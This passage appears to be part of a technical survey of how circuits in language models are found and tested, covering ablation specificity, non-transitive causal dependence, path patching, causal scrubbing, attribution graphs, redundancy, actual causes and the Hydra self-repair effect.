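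Methods have continued to improve on the benchmark. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition entry that combined edge pruning with three versions of EAP and got the best overall CMD and CPR.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

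Researchers compared circuits in sparse and ordinary models on 20 tasks they wrote, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few units as possible while reaching a target loss, and fixed all other units at their mean over the training data. Each unit was small, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary models of similar ability. The string-closing circuit had 12 units and 9 edges.

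Gao and colleagues describe these circuits as sufficient, because they still do the task when everything else is mean-ablated, and necessary, because ablating only the circuit severely damages performance. The second check is the removal shortcut again, so it doesn't rule out backups missing from the circuit. In a few cases the researchers removed apparently redundant units by hand and scaled up the remaining ones to compensate. That makes a circuit easier to read, but it no longer shows how many copies the model has.

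A different weakness of the sufficiency check is that the mask training rewards getting the task right rather than matching the full model, so a circuit could do the task in a way that the full model doesn't. Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted each pruned circuit's logits to correct its confidence, and said it was unclear whether this was justified in general.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program reproduced the main results and presented evidence that pruning can produce circuits that the unpruned model doesn't use. The researcher warned against judging circuits only by their size and task performance. Gao and colleagues had themselves written that mean ablation is an imperfect measure, and that full confidence would need some form of causal scrubbing.

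The best evidence for one of the circuits comes from a successful prediction rather than from ablation. When closing a list, the model has to know whether it is inside a nested list. The circuit seemed to work this out by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checking whether the average was high enough. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The unpruned model did make this mistake. If the circuit had existed only in the pruned model, the prediction would probably have failed. But ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the prediction doesn't confirm every detail of the circuit.

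### Is the circuit specific to its task?

A circuit can pass all of these tests and still not be specific to the task it is named after. If the model needs a component for everything it does, ablating that component will hurt performance on indirect-object identification, addition and science questions alike. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested for this with the EAP-IG and RelP circuits described earlier, which cover six tasks.

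They first checked whether each circuit mattered at all. Removing a tenth of a model's components will usually do harm whichever ones they are, so they compared each circuit with a control set of the same size, drawn at random from outside the circuit. They also matched the types of component. If a circuit had 10 MLP blocks and 13 heads, the control would have 10 other blocks and 13 other heads. Without this step, a circuit made mostly of MLP blocks might do more damage than random heads simply because a block does more than a head. The score is

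$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Necessity was clearly positive for most tasks when circuits consisted of heads and MLP blocks. It was low for Boolean logic, where several models started not far above chance.

The matching looks difficult in the Gemma models because their EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. A circuit with a tenth of Gemma 2 2B's components would include most of the model's MLP blocks, leaving too few outside it for a full match.

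Doing more damage than a random control still doesn't make a circuit specific, because the control leaves out exactly the components that every task might need. Li and Subramani therefore also removed the circuits of *other* tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the loss of accuracy on task $A$ when they ablate the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \text{average of } \Delta_A^B \text{ over the other tasks } B$$

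If ablating addition's own circuit cost 60 points of addition accuracy, and ablating the other five circuits cost 55 on average, the gap would be 5 points. These are the results, together with a measure of consistency, the typical share of one prompt's circuit that also belongs to the circuit for the whole task:

| Units | Method | Specificity gap | Consistency (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
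| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

For EAP-IG circuits made of whole components, ablating a task's own circuit did hardly more harm than ablating another task's. The gap was still only 1.6 points when Li and Subramani used mean ablation, so the result doesn't seem to be due to zero ablation, which can remove offsets that every task needs. However, the gap can't show a difference between the two circuits if ablating either circuit reduces accuracy to nearly zero.

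The gap is small mainly because different tasks' circuits overlap heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. The shared components probably do work that almost any task needs, as the first MLP block of GPT-2 small seems to do.

Excluding the components that two circuits shared didn't usually leave a task-specific circuit. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separately ablated the components that appeared in only one of the two circuits. For most tasks, ablating these components harmed the other tasks at least as much as the intended one. The exception was addition, whose unshared components accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

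A circuit can be correct without being specific, because a model may well reuse the same parts for many tasks. But a lack of specificity limits what the circuit explains and what engineers can do with it. If they edit or disable a component-level circuit to change one behaviour, they will probably change others too.

Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, except on indirect-object identification, where ablating the neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged. But the neurons that recurred across prompts made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear on at least 85% of prompts instead of half, almost none qualified. A neuron-level circuit may therefore identify something particular to the task while leaving out most of what the model uses on any given prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which they tested learned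 features, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

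## Nested dependence: components that act on the output through other components

Ablation experiments can produce a list of components that change the output when disabled, such as the 12 neurons in Yavuz's first study. A list like this is a causal graph of depth 1, because each component has one arrow, straight to the output. A nested circuit is deeper, because it also shows which components supply the inputs of others. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is nested. A previous-token head matters because an induction head uses its output, and the induction head matters because S-inhibition heads use its output.

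A list of components may be enough for someone who wants to know which parts of a model to edit. To explain how the model reaches its answer, we also need to know which components act through others. But Mueller points out that methods for finding these nested circuits often keep a component only if ablating it changes the final output, which is a test better suited to making a list. A component that helps to build an intermediate result can fail this test.

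### Why dependence may not carry along a chain

Mueller's argument has five steps:

1. Circuit methods often keep a component $A$ only if ablating it changes the output $y$.
2. In a nested circuit, $A$ may matter because another component $B$ depends on $A$, and $y$ depends on $B$.
3. These two dependences don't imply that $y$ depends on $A$.
4. So $A$ can help to produce $B$'s activation even though ablating $A$ leaves $y$ unchanged.
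5. The method then drops $A$, and the finished circuit contains $B$ without showing where its activation came from.

The third step is surprising, and Mueller supports it with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but doesn't survive because of the boulder, since without it there would be no danger. In philosophers' terms, counterfactual dependence is not *transitive*.

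The same thing can happen with numbers. Suppose that

$$B = A \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = B - A.$$

Changing $A$ changes $B$, and changing $B$ while holding $A$ fixed changes $y$. But changing $A$ never changes $y$, because $B$ changes by the same amount and $y = A - A = 0$. Like the boulder, $A$ affects the output in two ways that cancel out.

GPT-2 small contains a partial version of this. A name mover raises the score of "Mary", and head 10.7 lowers it in response, so ablating the name mover also removes some of the suppression. The total effect of the ablation is therefore smaller than the name mover's direct contribution.

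Some definitions of a circuit would keep $A$. For example, the minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues lets the researcher remove other components before testing $A$. With $B$ fixed at 0, the output is $-A$, so changing $A$ changes the output. The problem is greatest for methods that test each component only in an otherwise intact model.

Lewis's theory of causation avoids the problem by counting any chain of dependences as causation, but this oddly implies that the boulder caused the hiker's survival. Hall proposed two kinds of causation, production and dependence, and *Causes and Explanations* summarises his view as holding that only production is transitive. A nested circuit is meant to show how a model produces its answer, while ablation measures dependence.

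### Do neural networks meet the conditions for transitivity?

Halpern (2016), in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, worked out when dependence does carry along a chain. Suppose that changing $A$ would change $B$, that changing $B$ would change $y$, and that everything outside the chain is fixed. Then $y$ depends on $A$ if there are alternative values $a'$, $b'$ and $y'$, with $y'$ different from the actual output, such that

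- setting $A$ to $a'$ makes $B$ equal $b'$, and
- setting $A$ to $a'$ and $B$ to $b'$ makes the output $y'$.

Halpern also gives a pair of conditions that are easier to check from the graph:

- for every value that $B$ can take, some value of $A$ produces it, and
- $B$ lies on every path from $A$ to $y$, so it is a *bottleneck*.

The boulder example has no bottleneck, because the boulder threatens the hiker directly as well as causing the ducking. Halpern uses another example to show why a bottleneck isn't enough. A dog bites a man's right hand, so he presses the button that detonates a bomb with his left hand instead. The explosion depends on the button press, and the bite can affect the explosion only through that press. But the bite only changes which hand he uses, so the bomb would have gone off without it.

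Mueller argues that networks will rarely meet either set of conditions. Many neurons influence $B$ at once, so a single neuron $A$ is unlikely to determine its value. If a layer of $n$ neurons separates $A$ from a later neuron, there are $n$ paths between them, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. Single neurons, heads and features will therefore seldom be bottlenecks. The whole residual stream is one, but it is hard to interpret. Mueller concludes that we should assume by default that dependence in networks is not transitive.

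The conclusion doesn't follow from the argument about paths, though that argument is convincing for bottlenecks. Halpern's bottleneck conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the effects of several paths may cancel but don't have to. The more general conditions don't support the conclusion either. They hold everything outside the chain at its actual value, so $A$ doesn't have to determine $B$ by itself. A researcher can set $A$ to any new value and read off the resulting $B$, which automatically satisfies the first condition. The only remaining question is whether $y$ changed. Halpern proves that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so they are a restatement of the question and give no evidence of how often networks meet them.

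The residual stream does not guarantee transitivity either. Suppose the stream holds two numbers, later components use only the first, and $A$ changes only the second. Then, as in the dog-bite case, $A$ changes the stream and the stream determines the output, but $A$ has no effect on the output.

Mueller didn't measure how often dependence fails to carry through, and results from GPT-2 small are some evidence against treating failure as the default. According to Wang and colleagues, the model's previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads affect the output only through later heads. Yet all nine of these heads ranked high by noising effect in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' experiment.

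A logit difference can also take any value, so an effect of exactly zero would usually be a coincidence. In practice, the problem is more often that the effect is small. Mueller notes that $A$ can strongly affect $B$, and $B$ can strongly affect $y$, while $A$ has only a small effect on $y$. Researchers then apply a cutoff, which treats a small effect as no effect.

### A succession feature in Pythia-70M

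Mueller's main example comes from a circuit that Marks, Rager and colleagues, including Mueller, found in Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024). They used *sparse autoencoders*, small additional networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, plus an error term for what the features miss.

Marks and colleagues automatically grouped pieces of text by the model's internal activity while processing them. In one group, the model continued numbered sequences, for instance by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Two mechanisms worked together in the circuit for this group. Some features recognised a repeated pattern around a particular number, such as "A3 … A". Others, in the attention block of layer 3, promoted the next item in a sequence.

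The original circuit contained features that detect particular numbers. But one of the layer 3 succession features had no incoming edges, so the circuit didn't show how the model had worked out that it was in a sequence. Mueller ran the same method again with a different target. Instead of measuring each feature's effect on the probability of the next word, Mueller measured its effect on the activation of this succession feature. The new graph showed several stages beneath it:

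| Layer | Features for numbers | Features for punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | particular numbers | all commas |
| 1 | sequences of numbers, in any order | commas within lists of numbers |
| 2 | increasing sequences of numbers | comma-separated lists of numbers |

These fed more specialised features for continuing patterns, which fed the succession feature. The graph included features and edges absent from the original circuit.

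Marks and colleagues had described the succession features in this layer as general, because they advance letters as well as numbers, but Mueller concluded that this feature responds mainly to numbers. The choice of text may partly explain that, since the texts are number sequences, on which features for letters would have little effect.

The case shows that the choice of target can hide a whole stage of the computation. It doesn't show that non-transitivity was the reason. Marks and colleagues scored each edge by its estimated effect on the final output:

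$$\text{effect}(u \to d) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u' - u)$$

Here $u$ and $d$ are the activations of the earlier and later feature, $u'$ is the replacement value (zero in this experiment), and $m$ is the negative log-probability of the correct next word. They kept features with an effect of at least 0.4 and edges with an effect of at least 0.04. Suppose the succession feature had an effect of 0.5 and 20 earlier features contributed equally to it. Each edge would have an effect of 0.025, so the method would delete all 20 edges, even though nothing had cancelled out.

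Mueller used the same two cutoffs for the new graph, but they were now in units of the feature's activation instead of log-probability. If this made them less strict, it could explain some of the extra features. The effects were gradient-based estimates, because patching each of the model's nearly 600,000 features would take too long. Mueller labelled the features by hand and presents the result as an anecdote about a single feature.

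### How many local dependencies to keep

A researcher could repeat this for every feature in a circuit, but the graph would soon become unreadable. If each feature had 20 important inputs, there would be up to 8,000 features three steps back from the output, and many would explain little. Mueller's graph for the succession feature also contained features for citations in the form "[@12]", apparently because that format was common in the text.

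Mueller therefore proposes keeping some local dependencies, depending on what the circuit is for. A circuit used to edit or prune a model may need only the components that affect the output. A circuit used to predict a model's behavior on new inputs should also include components that matter mainly to other components, with priority given to those that most simplify the description of what the model does. By this standard, a feature for lists of numbers is more useful than one for citations.

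Mueller also recommends finding the circuit with more varied text and testing it on text that differs in controlled ways. This should filter out components that matter only in one format. Finally, researchers should read each edge as a claim about the two components it joins, and not assume anything about components further apart unless a bottleneck lies between them.

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't include a way to measure how much a feature simplifies the description, so researchers still have to use their judgement. Using varied text could also remove a feature that matters only on rare inputs, which is a problem if the model fails on those inputs.

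### Path patching

Path patching tests whether one component affects the output through another. In Wang and colleagues' version, the component at the start of the path is the *sender* and the one it is supposed to influence is the *receiver*:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the corrupted one, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's corrupted activation, keeping all other attention heads at their original values. Record the activation that the receiver would now have.
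3. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to this recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

This tells apart the two effects that cancel in the earlier example. Let $A$ be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| What the researcher corrupts | $B$ | $A$ as the output receives it | $y = B - A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
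| $A$ everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only the path from $A$ through $B$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| only the direct path from $A$ to the output | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues let the MLP blocks recompute in step 2, so an effect that passes from one head to another through an MLP block counts as a direct connection between the heads. In this form, path patching can show that the sender influences the receiver, but not that no MLP block was involved.

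Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. A two-layer network with connections that skip each layer becomes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the layers, and each of the four copies of $x$ belongs to one path. The researcher proposes a set of important paths and gives a different input to all the others. If the proposal is right, the output should stay the same.

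They used this to test the usual account of induction heads, in which the heads rely on what a previous-token head wrote, in a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. A score of 0% meant that the account was no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% meant that it reproduced the model's loss on every word.

| Paths in the proposal | Score |
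|---|---|
| the usual account | 28.2% |
| plus paths from the same words through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| plus paths from the last few words, so that longer phrases can match | 55.2% |
| plus paths that let one head repeat earlier words without a matching phrase | 73.5% |

The last addition came from looking at individual words. The simplified model did worse than the full model on names that had already appeared in the text, such as "Newport", which suggested that one of the induction heads also generally tended to repeat words. The usual account described a real mechanism but left out most of what these heads did.

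A high score shows that the chosen paths are *sufficient*, not complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components, where any majority gets a perfect score and the rest look irrelevant. Paths whose effects cancel also look unimportant if the researcher corrupts them together, as in the second row of the table for $A$ and $B$. Because the score is an average, a high one can also hide large errors on a few inputs.

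Path patching also shows only where information flows. A researcher could find the right path from a previous-token head to an induction head and still be wrong about what the previous-token head writes.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests both what the components represent and how they are connected. The researcher writes a simple algorithm and says which component carries out each step. The method then replaces activations in every way that should be harmless if the algorithm is right.

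*Causal scrubbing* illustrates this with a model that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component $A$ checks whether the first number is greater than 3, $B$ does the same for the second, and a later component $D$ checks whether either condition holds. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace $A$'s activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The researcher can't make the same swap for $B$, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. The method works backwards from the output, making such swaps at every step, so a single run may combine activations from dozens of inputs.

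The Redwood team tested a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They proposed that two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, while a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. They then added claims about how these heads get their information. On the scale below, 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is its loss when the labels are shuffled.

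| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| what the three heads check, and how the first two get their information | 88% |
| what the three heads check, and how the third gets its information | 84% |
| all of these claims | 72% |

The score fell as the hypothesis covered more of the nested structure. Small errors at each stage add up, so a hypothesis about only the last stage can score higher because it covers less.

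The team also tested induction in a two-layer attention-only model. The simple account recovered 35% of performance, and a more detailed one recovered 86%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from path patching. The team used text on which induction was likely to help. They also compared average losses, so doing too well on some inputs could offset doing badly on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prevented this by averaging the size of the error on each word.

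Causal scrubbing can reject a hypothesis about what a component represents, but passing the test doesn't prove it. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method can't distinguish which one a component detects. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

One of the developers later commented on the post that its main contribution had been negative results about interpretability, which led the team to give up interpretability work a few months later. He thought that the method makes explanations look bad because they are bad, and that this is partly why few others had adopted it. Another commenter replied that researchers had used it with reasonable success on very small models, including some that do modular arithmetic.

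### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An *interchange intervention* also tests an algorithm, but the researcher predicts a specific new answer rather than no change. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the researcher hypothesizes that one component holds the sum of the first two. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), the component should hold 9. If the researcher copies the component's activation from the second run into the first, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

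This is much more specific than a noising effect. If the network had output 7 or 40 after the swap, noising would still have shown that the component mattered, but the hypothesis about what it holds would have failed.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) provide the theory behind this test in *Causal Abstraction*. They treat the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, and ask whether intervening on a step of the algorithm has the same result as the corresponding intervention on the network. The match is rarely perfect, so they measure how well the algorithm approximates the network by how accurately it predicts the results of interventions. Researchers can also apply the interventions recursively, setting a component to the value it takes after an earlier swap, to test several stages of a nested algorithm together. Geiger and colleagues show that path patching is a case of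 this.

High accuracy is good evidence that the component holds the proposed value and that the rest of the network uses it, at least on the tested inputs. It doesn't rule out a different algorithm that makes the same predictions. The researcher also has to think of the algorithm first. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the structure that is there.

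### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs* in 2025 as part of circuit tracing, a method that doesn't need a hypothesis in advance. They train a set of features to replace the model's MLP blocks. For a given prompt, they then fix the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run, and add error terms for what the features fail to reproduce. With these held constant, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, words and error terms, and each contribution becomes an edge in the graph.

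In both Pythia-70M graphs, an edge's score was its estimated effect on the chosen target. In an attribution graph, an edge measures only the direct effect of one feature on the next. The researchers still remove features with little influence on the output, because the graph would otherwise be too large. But they ignore the signs of the edges when they add up influence along all paths, so $A$ in the example $y = B - A$ would stay in the graph. A feature with only a small influence could still fall below the cutoff.

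In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed Dallas features leading to Texas features, which led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which confirmed the middle step in the model itself. Without such an intervention, a graph describes the substitute features, which may not work the same way as the original MLP blocks. Each graph also covers only one prompt.

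Attribution graphs in their original form hold the attention weights fixed, so they show what a head copies from one position to another but not why the head attended there. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing where the name movers attend. An attribution graph of this circuit would show the name movers copying "Mary" to the last position but omit the steps that directed them to "Mary" instead of "John".

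## Redundancy: simultaneous causes, backups and self-repair

Ablation tests can also miss a component because the model can do without it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that the usual tests assume independence, meaning that removing component $A$ has the same effect whether or not $B$ is present. If $A$ and $B$ do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect, but removing both has a large effect. Three different arrangements can produce this pattern, and they are easy to confuse.

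### Overdetermination, preemption and additive contributions

Mueller explains the first two with another of Ned Hall's examples. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and it shatters. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken the bottle, the shattering is *overdetermined*. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been, Suzy's throw *preempts* Billy's. In both versions the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails Lewis's test.

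In a network, two active inputs to an OR gate overdetermine its output because the component receiving them is already at its maximum. Under preemption, the second component becomes active only when the first is missing.

The third arrangement involves no redundancy. Suppose ten heads each add 0.4 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", while the rest of the model favours "John" by 1. The total is 3. Removing one head lowers it to 2.6, and the model still answers "Mary". Each removal lowers the logit difference by the head's full contribution, but the answer doesn't change until the eighth, so a researcher who counts changed answers will miss the effects of the first seven.

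| | Overdetermination | Preemption | Additive contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second component in the intact model | active | inactive | active |
| Second component after ablating the first | unchanged | becomes active | unchanged |
| Effect of ablating the first alone | none | none, if the backup replaces it fully | its whole contribution |
| Effect of ablating both | large | large | the sum of the two |

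To tell these apart, researchers have to record what the second component does while the first is ablated. They also need a measure without a ceiling. Suppose two heads each add 5 to the logit difference and nothing else contributes. The probability of "Mary", computed over just the two names, is 99.995% with both heads, 99.3% with one and 50% with neither. Measured by probability, the heads look almost perfectly redundant, even though each contributes exactly half of the logit difference.

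Mueller expects redundancy to be much more common in neural networks than in examples like the rock-throwers. The neurons in an MLP layer all act at once, and some are likely to have similar effects on a later component, even if their functions differ. For example, a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms may both help a third to predict the names of countries, and on a narrow set of prompts a researcher might find that either is enough. Mueller also points out that engineers can prune or compress models with little loss of performance. That is good evidence of redundancy in a loose sense, but any of the three arrangements could allow some pruning.

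### A backup that noising and denoising both miss

Preemption is the hardest of the three for the standard tests. Let $x$ be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A primary component $P$ passes this information on, and a backup $B$ does so only if $P$ is off:

$$P = x, \qquad B = x\,(1-P), \qquad y = \max(P, B)$$

The backup needs $x$ as well as the absence of $P$. Otherwise it would switch on for every corrupted prompt.

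| Run | $P$ | $B$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, $P$ ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, $B$ ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, $P$ restored to its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, $B$ restored to its clean value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising finds neither component. Denoising finds $P$ but not the backup $B$, because $B$ is 0 on both the clean and corrupted inputs, so copying its clean value into the corrupted run changes nothing. Using both directions is enough to find the inputs to an OR gate, but it still misses a dormant backup.

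Mueller recommends a broader version of the two-way test, in which the researcher also injects high activations into inactive components. That would work here, since setting $B$ to 1 in the corrupted run gives an output of 1. But $B$ is never 1 in either ordinary run, so the researcher would have to guess the value or take it from a run in which $P$ had already been ablated. A high enough injected activation might also make some components produce the answer even though they never act as backups.

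As the table shows, ablating the primary $P$ has no effect when the backup is perfect, and neither does ablating the backup. Mueller's further claim that simple ablations would discover the primary in a case of preemption, and miss only the backup, therefore holds only if the compensation is incomplete. If the backup replaces only a share $r$ of what was lost, so that $B = r\,x\,(1-P)$, ablating $P$ lowers the output by $1-r$. With $r = 0.7$ the drop is 0.3, which is easy to see. With a cutoff of 0.05, the search would miss $P$ only if $r$ were above 0.95.

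A search over edges does better, because it reveals the primary even when the backup is perfect. If the researcher corrupts only the edge from $P$ to the output, $B$ still receives the normal value of $P$ and stays off, so the output falls to 0. The search still misses the backup, because the edge from $B$ to the output carries 0 in every ordinary run.

### Actual causes

Most people would say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's didn't, even though Lewis's test treats the two alike. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a definition that agrees with them. It simplifies two earlier versions that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. In a particular situation, $X = x$ is an *actual cause* of an outcome if three conditions hold:

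1. $X$ really had the value $x$, and the outcome really occurred.
2. There is another value $x'$, and a set $W$ of other variables, such that changing $X$ to $x'$ *while holding $W$ at its actual values* would have prevented the outcome.
3. $X$ contains nothing superfluous. ($X$ may be several variables together, and no smaller part of it may satisfy the first two conditions.)

If $W$ is empty, the second condition is the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have happened without the cause. The set $W$, its values and the alternative $x'$ together form a *witness*.

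In the bottle example, Halpern includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. It doesn't, so the variable is 0. If we hold the variable at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whichever variables we hold at their actual values, Suzy's rock still hits the bottle if Billy doesn't throw.

The network works the same way. In the clean run, $B$ is 0. If we hold it at 0 and set $P$ to 0, then $y = \max(0,0) = 0$, so $P$ is an actual cause of the output. $B$ being inactive is not an actual cause, since switching $B$ on wouldn't lower the output. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) explain in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* that holding other variables fixed stops them from compensating for the change.

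Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion includes the backup $B$ in the circuit, because $B$ matters once $P$ is removed. Under Halpern's definition, $B$ did nothing in this run. Both conclusions are reasonable. Someone explaining why the model produced this output needs the actual causes, while someone trying to disable the behaviour also needs to know about the backup.

Overdetermination gives a different result. In Halpern's example, lightning and a dropped match would each have started a forest fire alone. Changing one of them doesn't prevent the fire, whatever else we hold at its actual value, so only the pair is a cause, and each event is *part* of a cause. A vote works similarly, and is a fair model of many small contributions. If one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2, eight of the winner's supporters would have to switch sides to change the result. Any eight of the 17 are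 therefore a cause. There are 24,310 such groups, and each supporter is only part of a cause.

One limit of applying the definition to networks is that its results depend on the graph. Without a variable for Billy's rock hitting the bottle, Suzy's and Billy's throws would be interchangeable. Similarly, a researcher whose graph treats a whole attention layer as one node can't hold a single backup head at its actual value.

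Another limit comes from cancellation. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin who adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. That seems wrong, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. The earlier example of $y = B - A$ with $B = A$ has the same structure. Holding $B$ fixed makes $A$ a cause of an output it can't normally affect. This problem matters in practice because later components often cancel what earlier ones wrote.

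The search is also enormous, because each variable can be a candidate cause, held at its actual value, or left to respond, which gives $3^n$ combinations for $n$ variables. Strobel and colleagues found all the smallest causes of a network's prediction for systems of up to 28 variables, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ combinations, by ruling out large groups at once. In 68.7% of their cases, the prediction had more than one such cause. Their variables were facts about the input, such as a loan applicant's income, and not parts of the network. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small would give about $5 \times 10^{68}$ combinations, so methods that use witnesses on internal components have to restrict the search.

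### The Hydra effect

The best-known measurements of compensation in a larger model came from an attempt to automate ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance for the model's top answer in two ways:

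- The *direct effect* is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit, with everything else held fixed.
- The *total effect* is the change in the logit when the layer gets activations from other prompts and all later layers recompute.

In Halpern's terms, the direct effect is what we get by holding every other component at its actual value.

McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because ablation also deprives later layers of information. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. To find out why, they recorded every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical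 monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

McGrath and colleagues also found that some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted that answer was ablated. They call the lowering *erasure*. Erasure hides part of an ablation's effect, as head 10.7 does for the name movers. If an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and a later block responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the layer lowers the logit by only 0.3.

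At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. After ablations at earlier layers, later attention layers provided much of the compensation. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from reduced erasure. Compensation was also most regular at this layer, where a straight-line fit to the direct effect explained 92% of its variation.

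The most predictable part of the compensation came from MLP blocks that stopped suppressing the answer. This wasn't preemption, because no backup cause began producing the answer, as happens when a later attention layer takes over. A researcher looking for a backup after an ablation at layer 23 would mostly find components that had been suppressing the answer before the ablation.

Compensation doesn't require dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and it could still have contributed there.

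McGrath and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring for automated searches that compensation was typically below 100%, since this leaves some effect to detect. They were less sure how to divide responsibility between the layer that acts in the intact model and the layers that compensate for its removal, and suggested approaching the question through Halpern's work on actual causes.

### How much the model makes up for a missing head

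The Hydra experiments ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

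On a million tokens of text, Rushing and Nanda found that Pythia-1B partly compensated for the loss of many heads, and they saw the same pattern in other models. They found no simple rule for the amount of repair, which varied greatly from one token to the next for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so the correct token scored higher without the head. For a few heads with a sizeable direct effect, the size of that effect had no clear relation to the result of ablating them. An average such as "70% restored" can therefore include prompts where the model didn't compensate at all and prompts where it overcompensated.

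#### Repair by normalisation

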